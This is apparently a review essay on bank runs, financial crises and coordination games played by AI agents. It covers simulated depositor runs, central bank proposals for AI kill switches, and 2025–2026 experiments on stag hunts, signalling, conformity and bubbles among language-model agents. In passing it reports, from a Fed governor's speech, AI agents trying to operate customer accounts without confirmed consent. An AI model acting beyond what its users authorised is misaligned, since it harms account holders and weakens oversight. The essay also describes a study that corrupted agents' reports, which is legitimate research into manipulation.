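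Rajan and Ruaño simulated the panic of March 2023 at Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. They used Twitter data from that month to set how strongly talk about one bank affected depositors at another. In this simulation, 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35% of insured ones. First Republic lost 40% of its deposits and failed, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. In other simulations, runs on a bank were faster and more likely when its depositors had more contacts with each other. Failures at other banks rose sharply once the rate at which alarm spread between banks reached about 0.10 on the model's scale.

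The simulated banks failed in the same order as the real ones did in 2023, but the design made that likely. Rajan and Ruaño gave Silicon Valley Bank the weakest starting position and the lowest threshold for failure, and scripted some of the bad news. Their result on contacts between depositors is more informative, because they varied those contacts while keeping the banks' finances the same.

A third of the insured depositors withdrew, even though full insurance removes any reason to run in Diamond and Dybvig's model. This is a reason for caution about the method. Rajan and Ruaño compared the language model's choices with those of people in one laboratory bank-run experiment. As the bank became more fragile, the language model's choices moved in the same direction as the participants' but varied less. That supports using the language model to see which conditions make runs more likely, but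 gives little evidence on whether the predicted percentages are right. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the match worse.

### Speed and shared data

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) use theory instead of simulation to study what happens when AI investors replace human ones. They start with a model similar to the simplified bank in the section on rational expectations, but with the strength of the whole financial system in place of the bank's. An investor who stays pays *c*, and receives *b* if there is no crisis. When investors have slightly different private information, a crisis occurs if the system's strength is below *c*/*b*.

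More accurate private information doesn't change this threshold, but it makes the shift from calm to crisis more abrupt. Shared information can do more harm because it can bring back the two equilibria. This can happen when AI systems learn from the same data and use similar methods, since more of their information is then shared and less is private.

Speed raises the threshold itself. Suppose a human who tries to get out succeeds with probability *p*, an AI investor always succeeds, and AI makes up a share μ of all investors. The threshold becomes:

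(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

If *c*/*b* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.5, a system with only human investors fails when its strength is below 0.3. The threshold rises to 0.45 if half the investors are AI and to 0.6 if all of them are. In this model, slow investors protect the system because the money they fail to withdraw in time stays in it. Faster investors remove that protection even if they are no more nervous than the people they replace.

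This argument depends on AI investors being quick, but not on how they learn. The argument about shared data is harder to reconcile with the experiments. The 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 were the same program and saw the same number, an extreme case of shared information, yet they disagreed. Danielsson and Uthemann's investors would all have settled on the same equilibrium, because the theory assumes that everyone knows which one the group is playing. The copies had no way to know that.

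### What central banks have warned of and proposed

The Bank of England has taken up both concerns. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a conference in Portugal on 30 June 2026 that central banks should make sure the next surprise in technology doesn't become a test of financial stability, according to the Bank's page for her speech, *Agents of change* (2026). According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, she said firms were so far using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said trading agents that respond to the same triggers in similar ways "could amplify volatility in stress", and doubted that a human could realistically approve everything agents do.

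Breeden said the Bank was considering guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* quotes her as calling them "circuit breakers or kill switches". The Bank is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that she had already described such work in a letter in the spring, along with plans to include AI scenarios in the Bank's stress tests.

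In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr described a risk closer to the classic bank run. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer, but an AI agent could spot a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once. Barr warned that if many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before banks or regulators could react, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve.

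Barr said, without giving figures, that large banks already encounter AI agents that try to act in customers' accounts when the bank can't confirm that the customer has agreed. He called for strict authentication, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent may do. Consent and authentication deal mainly with fraud. They would slow a run only if customers had to approve each withdrawal themselves, which would remove much of the point of having an agent.

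CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a significant risk to the financial system. The worries it lists are cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure is poor evidence that people in finance expect AI agents to cause runs.

Researchers disagree about market-wide trading halts. Anand and colleagues recommend these circuit breakers in both the working paper and their summary for a wider audience, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Danielsson and Uthemann think such rules may not be enough, because capable AI systems could anticipate a halt and trade around it in other markets. They would prefer central banks to commit in advance to lend or buy automatically once prices fall by a certain amount. This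 would make strategies that profit only from further falls pointless. Like deposit insurance, the commitment is meant to remove the bad equilibrium before anyone acts on it.

Whether agents respond to such a promise depends on how they make decisions. A language-model agent can read about it and take it into account immediately, whereas a Q-learner changes its behaviour only after the policy has changed its rewards. If the Q-learner has already stopped taking the risky action, it may never encounter those new rewards. A trading halt alone also doesn't change its estimates, so it could resume selling as soon as the market reopened. The fund experiment with smaller losses suggests that limiting losses during training would help Q-learners more, because each default would then reduce their estimate of the risky action's value by less.

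### How much the simulations say about real markets

In their summary, Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. But most of those algorithms are probably very different from a simulated investor that faces the same decision about one fund half a million times.

The hot stove effect depends on the simulated Q-learner updating its estimate of staying only when it stays. Real investors can often avoid this limitation because funds publish their returns, so someone who has redeemed can still see what staying would have paid. A program that learned from those figures would correct an estimate that was too low without risking money. The effect should be stronger where investors can't see what they missed, as with a private loan they refused to make. Even published returns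 don't help if so many investors have left that staying has become a bad choice.

A firm can also turn off a program's learning before deploying it. That would prevent the slow drift towards redeeming, but the program would keep whatever it had learned by the end of training.

The language-model results are also less certain because DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 mini date from 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. A newer model might choose the same equilibrium every time, so its copies would no longer disagree. But if it always chose the safe one, in which everyone withdraws, the copies would run on a sound fund together.

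Real markets also contain people and many kinds of program. Anand and colleagues leave mixed groups for future research, and we can't infer how a mixed group would behave from the results for uniform groups. If Q-learners that have learned to avoid the risk of default redeem from a fund they share with language-model investors, the remaining investors lose money regardless of their own beliefs. A language model with information about the Q-learners may therefore redeem first.

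To apply any of this, supervisors would need to know which kinds of agent are in a market. Anand and colleagues want financial firms to disclose what types of AI they use and how they trained them, and Danielsson and Uthemann propose a register of the AI systems in each firm's critical functions.

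## 2025–2026: Language-model agents in coordination games

In the fund experiment, copies of DeepSeek R1 expected different equilibria, and the financial setting may have made some of them cautious. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers ran language models in plain stag hunts, which have no financial setting. The results range from no cooperation to almost complete cooperation, and the hardest games didn't produce the worst results.

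### Four models that never hunted stag

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four models in one group: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Hunting stag paid each agent 10 if all four did it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always paid 3. The agents played three rounds and wrote out their reasoning before each choice. They could learn from earlier rounds only by reading a list of everyone's choices.

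Hunting stag is worthwhile in this game if the other three agents are more than 30% likely to all join, so each must be about 67% likely to join. Without communication, no agent chose stag in any round. Each earned 9 over the three rounds instead of the 30 it would have earned if all four had hunted stag, and as the record of hare choices grew, agents had no reason to expect the others to switch.

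Groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family, chose stag 52.2% of the time. Their average payoff was 17.9. It would have been about 20 if every stag hunt had succeeded, so roughly one stag choice in eight must have failed. Most groups therefore agreed, some on stag and some on hare.

Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that similar training gives related models similar habits, which helps them coordinate. However, the prompt they published doesn't tell agents who their partners are, so in the first round an agent couldn't have known that a related model was in the group. Some of the improvement may reflect which models were playing.

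### Fifteen models and 317 stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each built around a two-player game. In the 317 stag hunts, each side chooses between a safe option and a risky one that is best for both if both choose it, such as adopting a costly safety practice. The same model chose separately for each side, and each game lasted one round, so there was no earlier play to learn from. Another model had assigned payoffs between 0 and 10, but the main test described the outcomes only in words, so the players couldn't calculate a threshold and had to judge the risk from the story.

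On average, the models reached the best outcome in 57% of the stag hunts. Their results in the prisoner's dilemma help to explain why they missed it in the rest:

| Model | Best outcome in stag hunts | Best outcome in prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |

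Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in nearly all the prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperating means giving up a higher payoff. It did worse in the stag hunts, where a player gives up nothing by cooperating if the other side does too, so selfishness can't explain the worse result. Gemini 3 Flash defected in most prisoner's dilemmas and took the risk of cooperating in most stag hunts, which is close to the game-theoretic strategy for a self-interested player who trusts others to see their own interest.

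Stronger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-4o reached the best outcome in 72% of the stag hunts, compared with 31% for the much newer GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro reached it in 31%, compared with 85% for a smaller model from the same family. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead of having each model play itself, the rate of best outcomes across all the games was six percentage points lower.

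### Ten copies that mostly succeeded

Joining is much riskier in the ten-agent hunt that Ilami and Heydari designed than in the four-agent one, because it is the better choice only if each of the other nine hunters is about 94.5% likely to join. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, played 20 rounds. Ilami and Heydari required all ten to join for the hunt to succeed because the copies coordinated too easily under any weaker rule.

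The researchers varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. They measured each group's total payoff, counting each round 5% less than the one before. On this measure, a group that always hunts stag scores 2,566 and one that always hunts hare scores 1,540. Groups averaged 2,082 when nobody could see any particular agent's choices and 2,408 when everyone could see everyone's.

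This is only weak evidence that the extra information helps, because there were only 12 runs of each kind and the trend across all levels of visibility was not statistically significant. In a random pair of runs, one from each extreme, the run without the extra information would slightly more often have the higher payoff. The lower average without that information must therefore come from a few very bad runs. Even without it, agents learned after each round how many had chosen hare, which is most of what a stag hunter needs to know.

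In one variation, agents could see fewer of the others' choices, and mostly in the last third of the game. Those groups averaged 1,247, less than the 1,540 they would have earned by hunting hares throughout. With so few runs, this too could be chance, but a total below 1,540 is possible only if agents keep hunting the stag when too few others join them. These groups were miscoordinating, and they earned less than they would have if shared pessimism had led them all to hunt hares.

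Ilami and Heydari also found that agents copied the others they could see, more strongly in the stag hunt than in any of the other five games. When the share of visible agents that had hunted stag was ten percentage points higher, an agent was 6.6 percentage points more likely to hunt stag. The choices of agents it couldn't see had almost no effect.

### High effort in the minimum-effort game

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, gave 41 open-weight models a version of the game in which van Huyck's students had mostly sunk to the lowest effort. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and these ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of a model each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and earned:

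2 × lowest effort in the group − own effort

The ten agents played five rounds and could read the results of earlier ones. Each extra step of effort lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but raises it by 2 if everyone else goes at least as high, the same ratio as in the students' game. The step is worthwhile on average only if the other nine are more than 50% likely to all go that high. If they choose independently, each must be about 93% likely to do so. Even so, 64% of the results were close to the best outcome, in which all ten choose 10.

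The same models did far worse in games that reward selfishness. They came close to the best outcome only 0.5% of the time when sharing a limited resource and 2.4% of the time in a public-goods game, where each agent benefits from others' contributions but does better by not contributing. Their high effort therefore doesn't seem to come from a general willingness to sacrifice.

Set side by side, the three experiments with stated payoffs run almost opposite to what independent choice would predict:

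| Experiment | Players | How likely each of the others must be to join | Result without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou | 4 different models | 67% | No agent chose stag |
| Kumar and colleagues | 10 copies | 93% | 64% near the best outcome |
| Ilami and Heydari | 10 copies | 94.5% | 81% of the highest possible payoff with no choices visible, 94% with all visible |

One possible reason is that copies of a model tend to do the same thing. If the other nine agents act as a bloc, as in Güth's approach, the thresholds fall to 50% in the minimum-effort game and 60% in the ten-agent hunt. But the 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 did not act as a bloc, so copies of a model don't reliably do so.

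The prompts also differed. Kumar and colleagues told agents that the best outcome for everyone was for all to choose 10, and Ilami and Heydari also praised the better equilibrium in their prompt. Madmoun and Lahlou told agents that all-stag was the best collective outcome too, but they described hunting hare as the safe, low-risk outcome and asked agents to analyse the risk of coordination failure. An agent that follows those instructions spends much of its reasoning on what could go wrong. Kumar and colleagues also tried a prompt without the sentence about everyone choosing 10, and found that the change made no difference across their six games. Nobody has yet run the four-agent hunt with the more encouraging wording, or with four copies of one model, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

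### Pessimism learned from another game

Madmoun and Lahlou also found that agents can carry pessimism from one game into another. They used a public-goods game in which four agents receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and is split equally, so an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes. Agents can also pay to punish one another.

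Some groups first played a series of shorter games in which defecting usually pays. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson from each game, and the researchers added it to the agents' next prompt. One lesson was that defecting from the start was best in a three-round game.

| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short games, with strategic lessons | 153.6 |
| Short games, with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully" | 251.1 |

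Agents would have earned 200 each if nobody in their group had contributed or punished, so the groups that received lessons earned less than they would have by doing neither. The researchers found pessimism carried over from earlier games in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the groups that received lessons, and in less than 5% from the groups that received bland advice. One agent concluded in the first round that mutual defection would dominate, so it should defect first.

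The lessons were reasonable for three-round games without punishment, but the agents applied them to a longer game in which punishment might have sustained cooperation. Unlike a Q-learner, a language-model agent can become pessimistic by reading two or three sentences, even if it has never seen cooperation fail in the game it is about to play.

### Guessing what an unfamiliar partner means

Agents can also fail because they expect too much of each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work together when they first meet, without practice or prior agreement. This could happen whenever two companies' agents meet.

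Their main example is a game called Cat & Dog. The first agent sees either a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which. Both gain 10 if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first agent can turn on a light for free, but the rules don't specify what the light means. It can instead give up 5 to remove a wall so that the second agent sees the animal, which leaves them with a guaranteed gain of 5. Either agent can also end the game for a small reward, 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

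Let *q* be the probability that the second agent reads the light as the first one intended. Using the light and having the partner guess is worth:

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

This is more than 5 only if *q* is above 0.75. Without an agreed meaning, "on" could mean cat as easily as dog, so *q* is about one half and the first agent should remove the wall.

Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned it on for a cat, so it did well with another copy of itself. In one game it wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer this code but still used it, while its partner, GPT-5.2, interpreted "on" as naturally meaning dog. On average, pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5.

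Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and a Ministral model made the simpler mistake of turning on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the right strategy and removed the wall.

When Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, they more often concluded that a shared convention existed, and they coordinated less well. But Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with longer reasoning. Greater ability doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

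When the researchers then told each agent that its partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but now did so about 5% of the time, instead turning on the light for both animals. In theory, knowing that the partner is a copy should help, because an agent can ask how it would interpret the light in its partner's place. Like the agents that predict themselves in Meulemans and colleagues' theory, GPT-5.2 treated its own reasoning as evidence about its copy. But that evidence is useful only if the copies interpret the light the same way, and most of these models didn't interpret it consistently.

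As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues give every agent a text of general principles for coordinating with strangers before it knows which game it will play. With this text, pairs of models in Cat & Dog consistently chose the certain 5 over the chance of 10, which only partners who shared a code could get. Developers still have to agree on the text in advance, but one text can cover many situations. The researchers also found that an automated search could produce better principles than the ones they wrote by hand.

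### How a thousand agents reach agreement

Agents agree much more easily when they can see each other's choices and revise their own. In a 2026 *Science Advances* study, reported by the news site ScienceAlert, researchers tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families in groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The agents then took turns seeing what all the others had chosen and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward, and no instructions to agree or follow the majority.

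Most models tended to switch to the more popular option, so a small lead could grow until every agent had made the same choice. The models differed mainly in how strongly they favored the majority option. When this tendency is weak, choices are more random, and agreement becomes extremely unlikely beyond a certain group size. ScienceAlert gives this limit as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement in the largest group.

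In Cat & Dog, by contrast, an agent gets one attempt and can't see how its partner reads the light until it is too late. The agents in the *Science Advances* study could see a convention forming, so they didn't need to guess one. They also risked nothing while it formed, unlike a hunter who goes after a stag alone.

### Why conformity can lock in a bad choice

A group that follows the majority can settle on a bad option as easily as on a good one, because its members consider only how popular an option is. Suppose each agent in a large group copies the majority of three others chosen at random. If a share *x* of the group has chosen option A, an agent will choose A with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. This is the same curve as in the earlier example of the project worth joining only if enough others do, so everyone ends up with whichever option more than half of them started with.

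Some independent judgement may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose A is better, and one time in ten an agent ignores the others and chooses A on its merits. If everyone starts with B, the share choosing A rises to one sixth and stops there, because conformity pulls agents back to B as fast as independent judgement moves them to A. The share must pass one third before conformity starts to help. The bad outcome stops being stable only if agents judge for themselves more than one time in nine.

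A temporary disturbance can therefore do lasting damage. If it pushes a group that has agreed on A below one third, the group will sink to one sixth and stay there after the disturbance ends. Giordano De Marzo, one of the study's researchers, told ScienceAlert that later work had found this kind of persistence in groups of language models. He said that agents that behave well individually can settle into "stable, collectively misaligned states purely through conformity", but gave no details of that experiment.

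Following the majority can be rational in a stag hunt. If eight of the nine other hunters went after hares last time, a hare is probably the best choice this time. Conformity and self-fulfilling pessimism then produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from the choices alone whether an agent worked out its best response or just copied the others. The *Science Advances* experiment shows that agents will copy even when they have nothing to gain by it.

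### When to believe a costless message

If hunters can talk before they choose, each can announce that they intend to hunt stag. Game theorists call this *cheap talk* because it doesn't directly change the payoffs or commit anyone to a choice. Whether to believe the announcement depends on what a hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare would want the others to do.

In the four-agent hunt, an agent that hunts hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the others do. It therefore gains nothing by claiming it will hunt stag, while an agent that plans to hunt stag has good reason to say so, which makes the claim fairly believable. The claim would be even more believable if hare hunters preferred that others hunt hare too, because they would then want to announce their plans honestly.

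The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a small change in the payoffs can make the message uninformative. In his example, two players who cooperate get 9 each and two who play safe get 7 each. A player who plays safe while the other cooperates gets 8, and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who plans to play safe now gets 1 more if the other cooperates, so that player would also promise to cooperate. Both kinds of player send the same message, so the listener can't tell them apart.

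Group size also matters. Suppose you think each other agent has a 50% chance of planning to hunt stag. Those planning to hunt stag always say "stag", and those planning to hunt hare sometimes say it too. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, if all three others say "stag", joining is worthwhile as long as hare hunters lie less than about 49% of the time. In the ten-agent hunt, where you would need all nine others to say "stag", hare hunters must lie less than about 6% of the time.

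### What one word achieved

Madmoun and Lahlou let each agent broadcast a single word before it chose. In groups of four different models, the rate of stag choices rose from 0% to 96.7%. In groups of same-family pairs, it rose from 52.2% to 100%, and every agent earned the maximum of 30. Agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, probably because they don't name an action.

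The payoffs stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from a change in what agents expected or in how they reasoned. The messages may not account for all of the improvement, because the communication prompt also told agents that their goal was to send a message that would help them coordinate, which the silent groups' prompt did not. To separate the two effects, researchers could give agents the same instruction but not deliver their messages.

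Messages help less reliably in other games. In the public-goods game, they raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average payoffs from 184 to 128, because other agents exploited and punished those that announced cooperation. Cobben and colleagues tested messages in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. When models read that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%. A believable promise to cooperate gives the other player a reason to cooperate in a stag hunt but a reason to be aggressive in Chicken.

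Across all six of Cobben and colleagues' games, the most effective intervention was a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. A mediator can tell both sides which equilibrium to aim for, whereas two players sending messages still have to agree on one.

### When the reports are wrong

A group that relies on messages is vulnerable to false ones. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Groups of two to five copies of one model played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. The payoffs were 4 for a successful stag hunt, 2 for a hare and 0 for a failed stag hunt. The agents chose in turn, and each could read the reports of the agents before it and the full record of earlier rounds.

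The researchers secretly selected some agents and reversed their choices. If a selected agent chose stag, the others read that it had chosen hare, and the game treated it as a hare hunter. The reversals misled the agents that chose later and directly changed the result of the hunt.

In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the results were:

| Agents whose choices the researchers reversed | Hunts that succeeded | Hunts that would have succeeded on the agents' original choices |
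|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 12% | 78% |

Most of the collapse follows directly from reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the researchers reverse four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left and the hunt must fail, however much the agents trust each other. In the few hunts that succeeded, at least two of the reversed agents must have originally chosen hare.

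The fall from 97% to 78% is a better measure of how much the false reports discouraged the agents. It is modest for such heavy corruption, but the hunt can also succeed without all five agents. An agent should hunt stag if it thinks each of the others is at least about 39% likely to do so. If the hunt needed all five, the threshold would be 84%, and a single false report of a hare could lead everyone else to give up. Liu and colleagues ran no five-agent groups without corruption, so the total effect could be somewhat larger.

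Agents that hadn't been selected chose stag less often as corruption increased. When corruption was heavy, their choices fit the false public record better than the hidden true one. They had no way to know that the record was false, so this was a sensible response to bad information. Designers can therefore help keep a group cooperating by protecting the reports and by requiring fewer participants. Requiring fewer participants also protects against broken agents.

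### Pessimism, caution, wording or error

An agent that hunts hare may assign a low probability to the others hunting stag. It may instead assign a fairly high probability but require more certainty than the payoffs justify. It may also be reacting to the wording of the prompt, or it may have misunderstood the game. These causes call for different remedies, and the agent's choices alone are often not enough to distinguish them.

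There is good evidence that agents' forecasts about one another matter, since agents changed their behaviour when messages, lessons or false reports gave them different information about each other, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Liu and colleagues compared their agents' choices with simple rules that use the public reports to estimate the chance that others will hunt stag, then apply the correct threshold. The choices matched these rules fairly well, but this doesn't show that the agents made any such calculation, because an agent that just copied the majority would often make the same choices.

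The evidence on excessive caution is much weaker, because none of these experiments measured it directly. Liu and colleagues asked agents for a confidence score, but not for the probability that enough others would hunt stag. Claude 4.5 Opus's mixed record in the stag hunts could come from a low estimate of that probability or from a reluctance to take risks on someone else's behalf. In Cat & Dog, many models instead took a gamble they should have refused.

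How a game is presented clearly affects play in some games. Cobben and colleagues tested pure coordination games, in which two players only have to pick the same option. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, models matched 10.5 percentage points less often, which suggests that many had been choosing whichever came first. In Cat & Dog, Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, without changing the payoffs or anyone's reason to expect a shared code. GPT models then removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often.

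Some failures are plainly errors of reasoning. An agent that turns on the light for both animals gives its partner no information, whatever the partner believes. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in a public-goods game where the shared pot quadrupled before the four players split it. An agent therefore got back every token it contributed, even if nobody else contributed. The recorded cooperation rate without messages was 0%. Low expectations of others' contributions can't explain that result, although they might explain the same behaviour in a stag hunt.

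Researchers could separate the effects of forecasts and caution by asking each agent how likely the others are to join, then varying the value of a hare without changing the wording. Suppose a shared stag is worth 20 to each player in a two-player hunt, and an agent thinks its partner is 80% likely to join. It should hunt stag until a hare is worth 16, which is 80% of 20. If it switches to hare at 12, it is too cautious, and better information about its partner may not help. An agent that switches at 16 has a sound decision rule, so changing its behaviour would require changing its forecast.

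## 2025–2026: Language-model agents as forecasters and traders

A stag hunter has to guess what a few others will do, while a trader has to guess a price that depends on all the traders' guesses. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models' forecasts of such prices have errors that average zero, as rational expectations predicts.

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the Amsterdam forecasting experiment with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in each market. In the cobweb market, where high forecasts lower the price, people had settled near the equilibrium of 60 within about ten periods. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 about 25. In the asset market, where high forecasts raise the price, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long, slow swings. Like people, both models extrapolated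 trends in the asset market but not in the cobweb market.

GPT-4 did this well only when it could see enough of its own earlier reasoning. It always had every past price and its own past forecasts, but when it could see its reasoning from only one previous period instead of three, prices didn't converge in either kind of market.

One of the GPT-3.5 bubbles ended after a copy lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the price to rise further. This was probably random variation in the model's output. The price stopped rising, and the other copies gradually lowered their forecasts too.

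### Errors in a single forecast

Some errors appear before agents interact. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 to play either the head of a household forecasting its income or a chief executive forecasting profits. Each began with a forecast of 3% growth and received two pieces of news, each either +5% or −5%. One was about its own income or firm, and the other was about the national economy.

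By Wang and Liu's standard, a new forecast should be a weighted average of the old forecast and the two numbers in the news, with weights that sum to one. If both pieces of news are good, any such average lies between 3% and 5%. In the role of households, DeepSeek-V3 forecast 4.8% on average, but GPT-4o forecast 7.0% and Gemini 9.3%. The estimated weights summed to between 1.3 and 2.7, depending on the model and the role. Every model gave more weight to news about itself than to national news.

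These figures may exaggerate the error. Playing a chief executive, DeepSeek-V3 answered exactly 8%, which is 3 + 5, in all 30 trials with two pieces of good news. It seems to have added the news to what it already expected, which is a possible reading of the prompt. GPT-4o, playing a household, raised its forecast by 4 points after good news and cut it by 8 after bad news. Wang and Liu interpret this as loss aversion, but the good news was only 2 points above the old forecast and the bad news was 8 points below it, so a forecaster who averaged the old forecast and the news would also react more to the bad news.

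Training only partly fixed the problem. Wang and Liu trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples that gave a weight of 0.4 to the old forecast, 0.4 to the agent's own news and 0.2 to national news. After two pieces of good news, the correct answer was 4.2%, but the trained household answered 6% every time. It had added the correctly weighted news (2 + 1) to the full old forecast of 3%, rather than to 40% of it. The model had apparently learned how to weight the news but not to reduce the weight on the old forecast.

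For an agent on its own, overreaction only makes the forecast wrong. In an asset market, it also moves the price towards the forecast.

### Two tests of rational expectations

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where this can happen. Six copies of a model forecast the price of a share for 50 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 3 each period, and money in the bank earns 5%. The price in each period is:

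price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth (3/0.05). The agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the price equation. They earn up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. They can't forecast more than 1,000, but they learn of this limit only when they try to exceed it.

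Agents forecast each price knowing only the prices up to two periods earlier. If they expect the latest known price to repeat, the price's distance from 60 shrinks by about 5% a period. If they expect that distance to be 1.5 times as large, it grows by 43% a period (1.5/1.05), and a price that starts at 70 reaches the ceiling in 13 periods. The market is therefore stable when agents expect little change and unstable when they extrapolate strongly.

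The first test asks whether forecasts are unbiased. Saxena and colleagues fit this equation to each agent's record:

actual price = *a* + *b* × forecast

Under rational expectations, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If the data clearly reject this, the agent is biased.

The second test applies to bubbles, because rational expectations don't rule them out. A price above 60 is worth paying if everyone expects it to rise fast enough to make up for the low dividend. Under the equation, its distance from 60 must then grow by exactly 5% a period. At that rate, a price of 70 would take about 92 periods to reach the ceiling, so a bubble that grows much faster is speculative.

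The table shows ten of the results, including those of people in the original experiment. A bubble here means a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

| Six copies of | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods for the price to halve after a bubble's peak | Biased agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 8.6 | 75% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 13.7 | 83% |
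| o3 | 100% | 810 | 2.7 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.3 | 40% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 | – | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 66 | – | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | 0% |
| *People* | 83% | 790 | 3.2 | 69% |

Twelve of the 15 models failed the first test. Five of them formed bubbles. The other seven did not, but at least 79% of their agents were biased. The remaining three models, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models, stayed at or very near 60 with mostly unbiased forecasts.

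The proportion of biased agents is a poor indicator of how badly a market misprices an asset. GPT-4.1's prices stayed close to 60 even though most of its agents were biased, while o3's agents priced the asset at 13 times its value even though few of them were biased. Wild price swings probably make a consistent bias harder to detect.

On the second test, nearly all of o3-mini's and Qwen3-14B's bubbles grew too fast to be rational, as did 71% of OLMO-Think's. Only 17% of o3's did, but this is weak evidence that o3 was rational. Its bubbles took about eight periods to peak, and at 5% a period the price's distance from 60 would have grown by only about half in that time. The test uses only the periods before the rise first slows, which may be too few to support a conclusion.

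Reasoning made bubbles more likely in at least one model. Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in all 20 runs when it could reason before answering, and in none of 40 when Saxena and colleagues turned reasoning off. With reasoning off and a prompt that encouraged it to look for accelerating trends, it formed bubbles in about half of 40 runs. The researchers suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate an accelerating trend but don't calculate that the share is worth 60.

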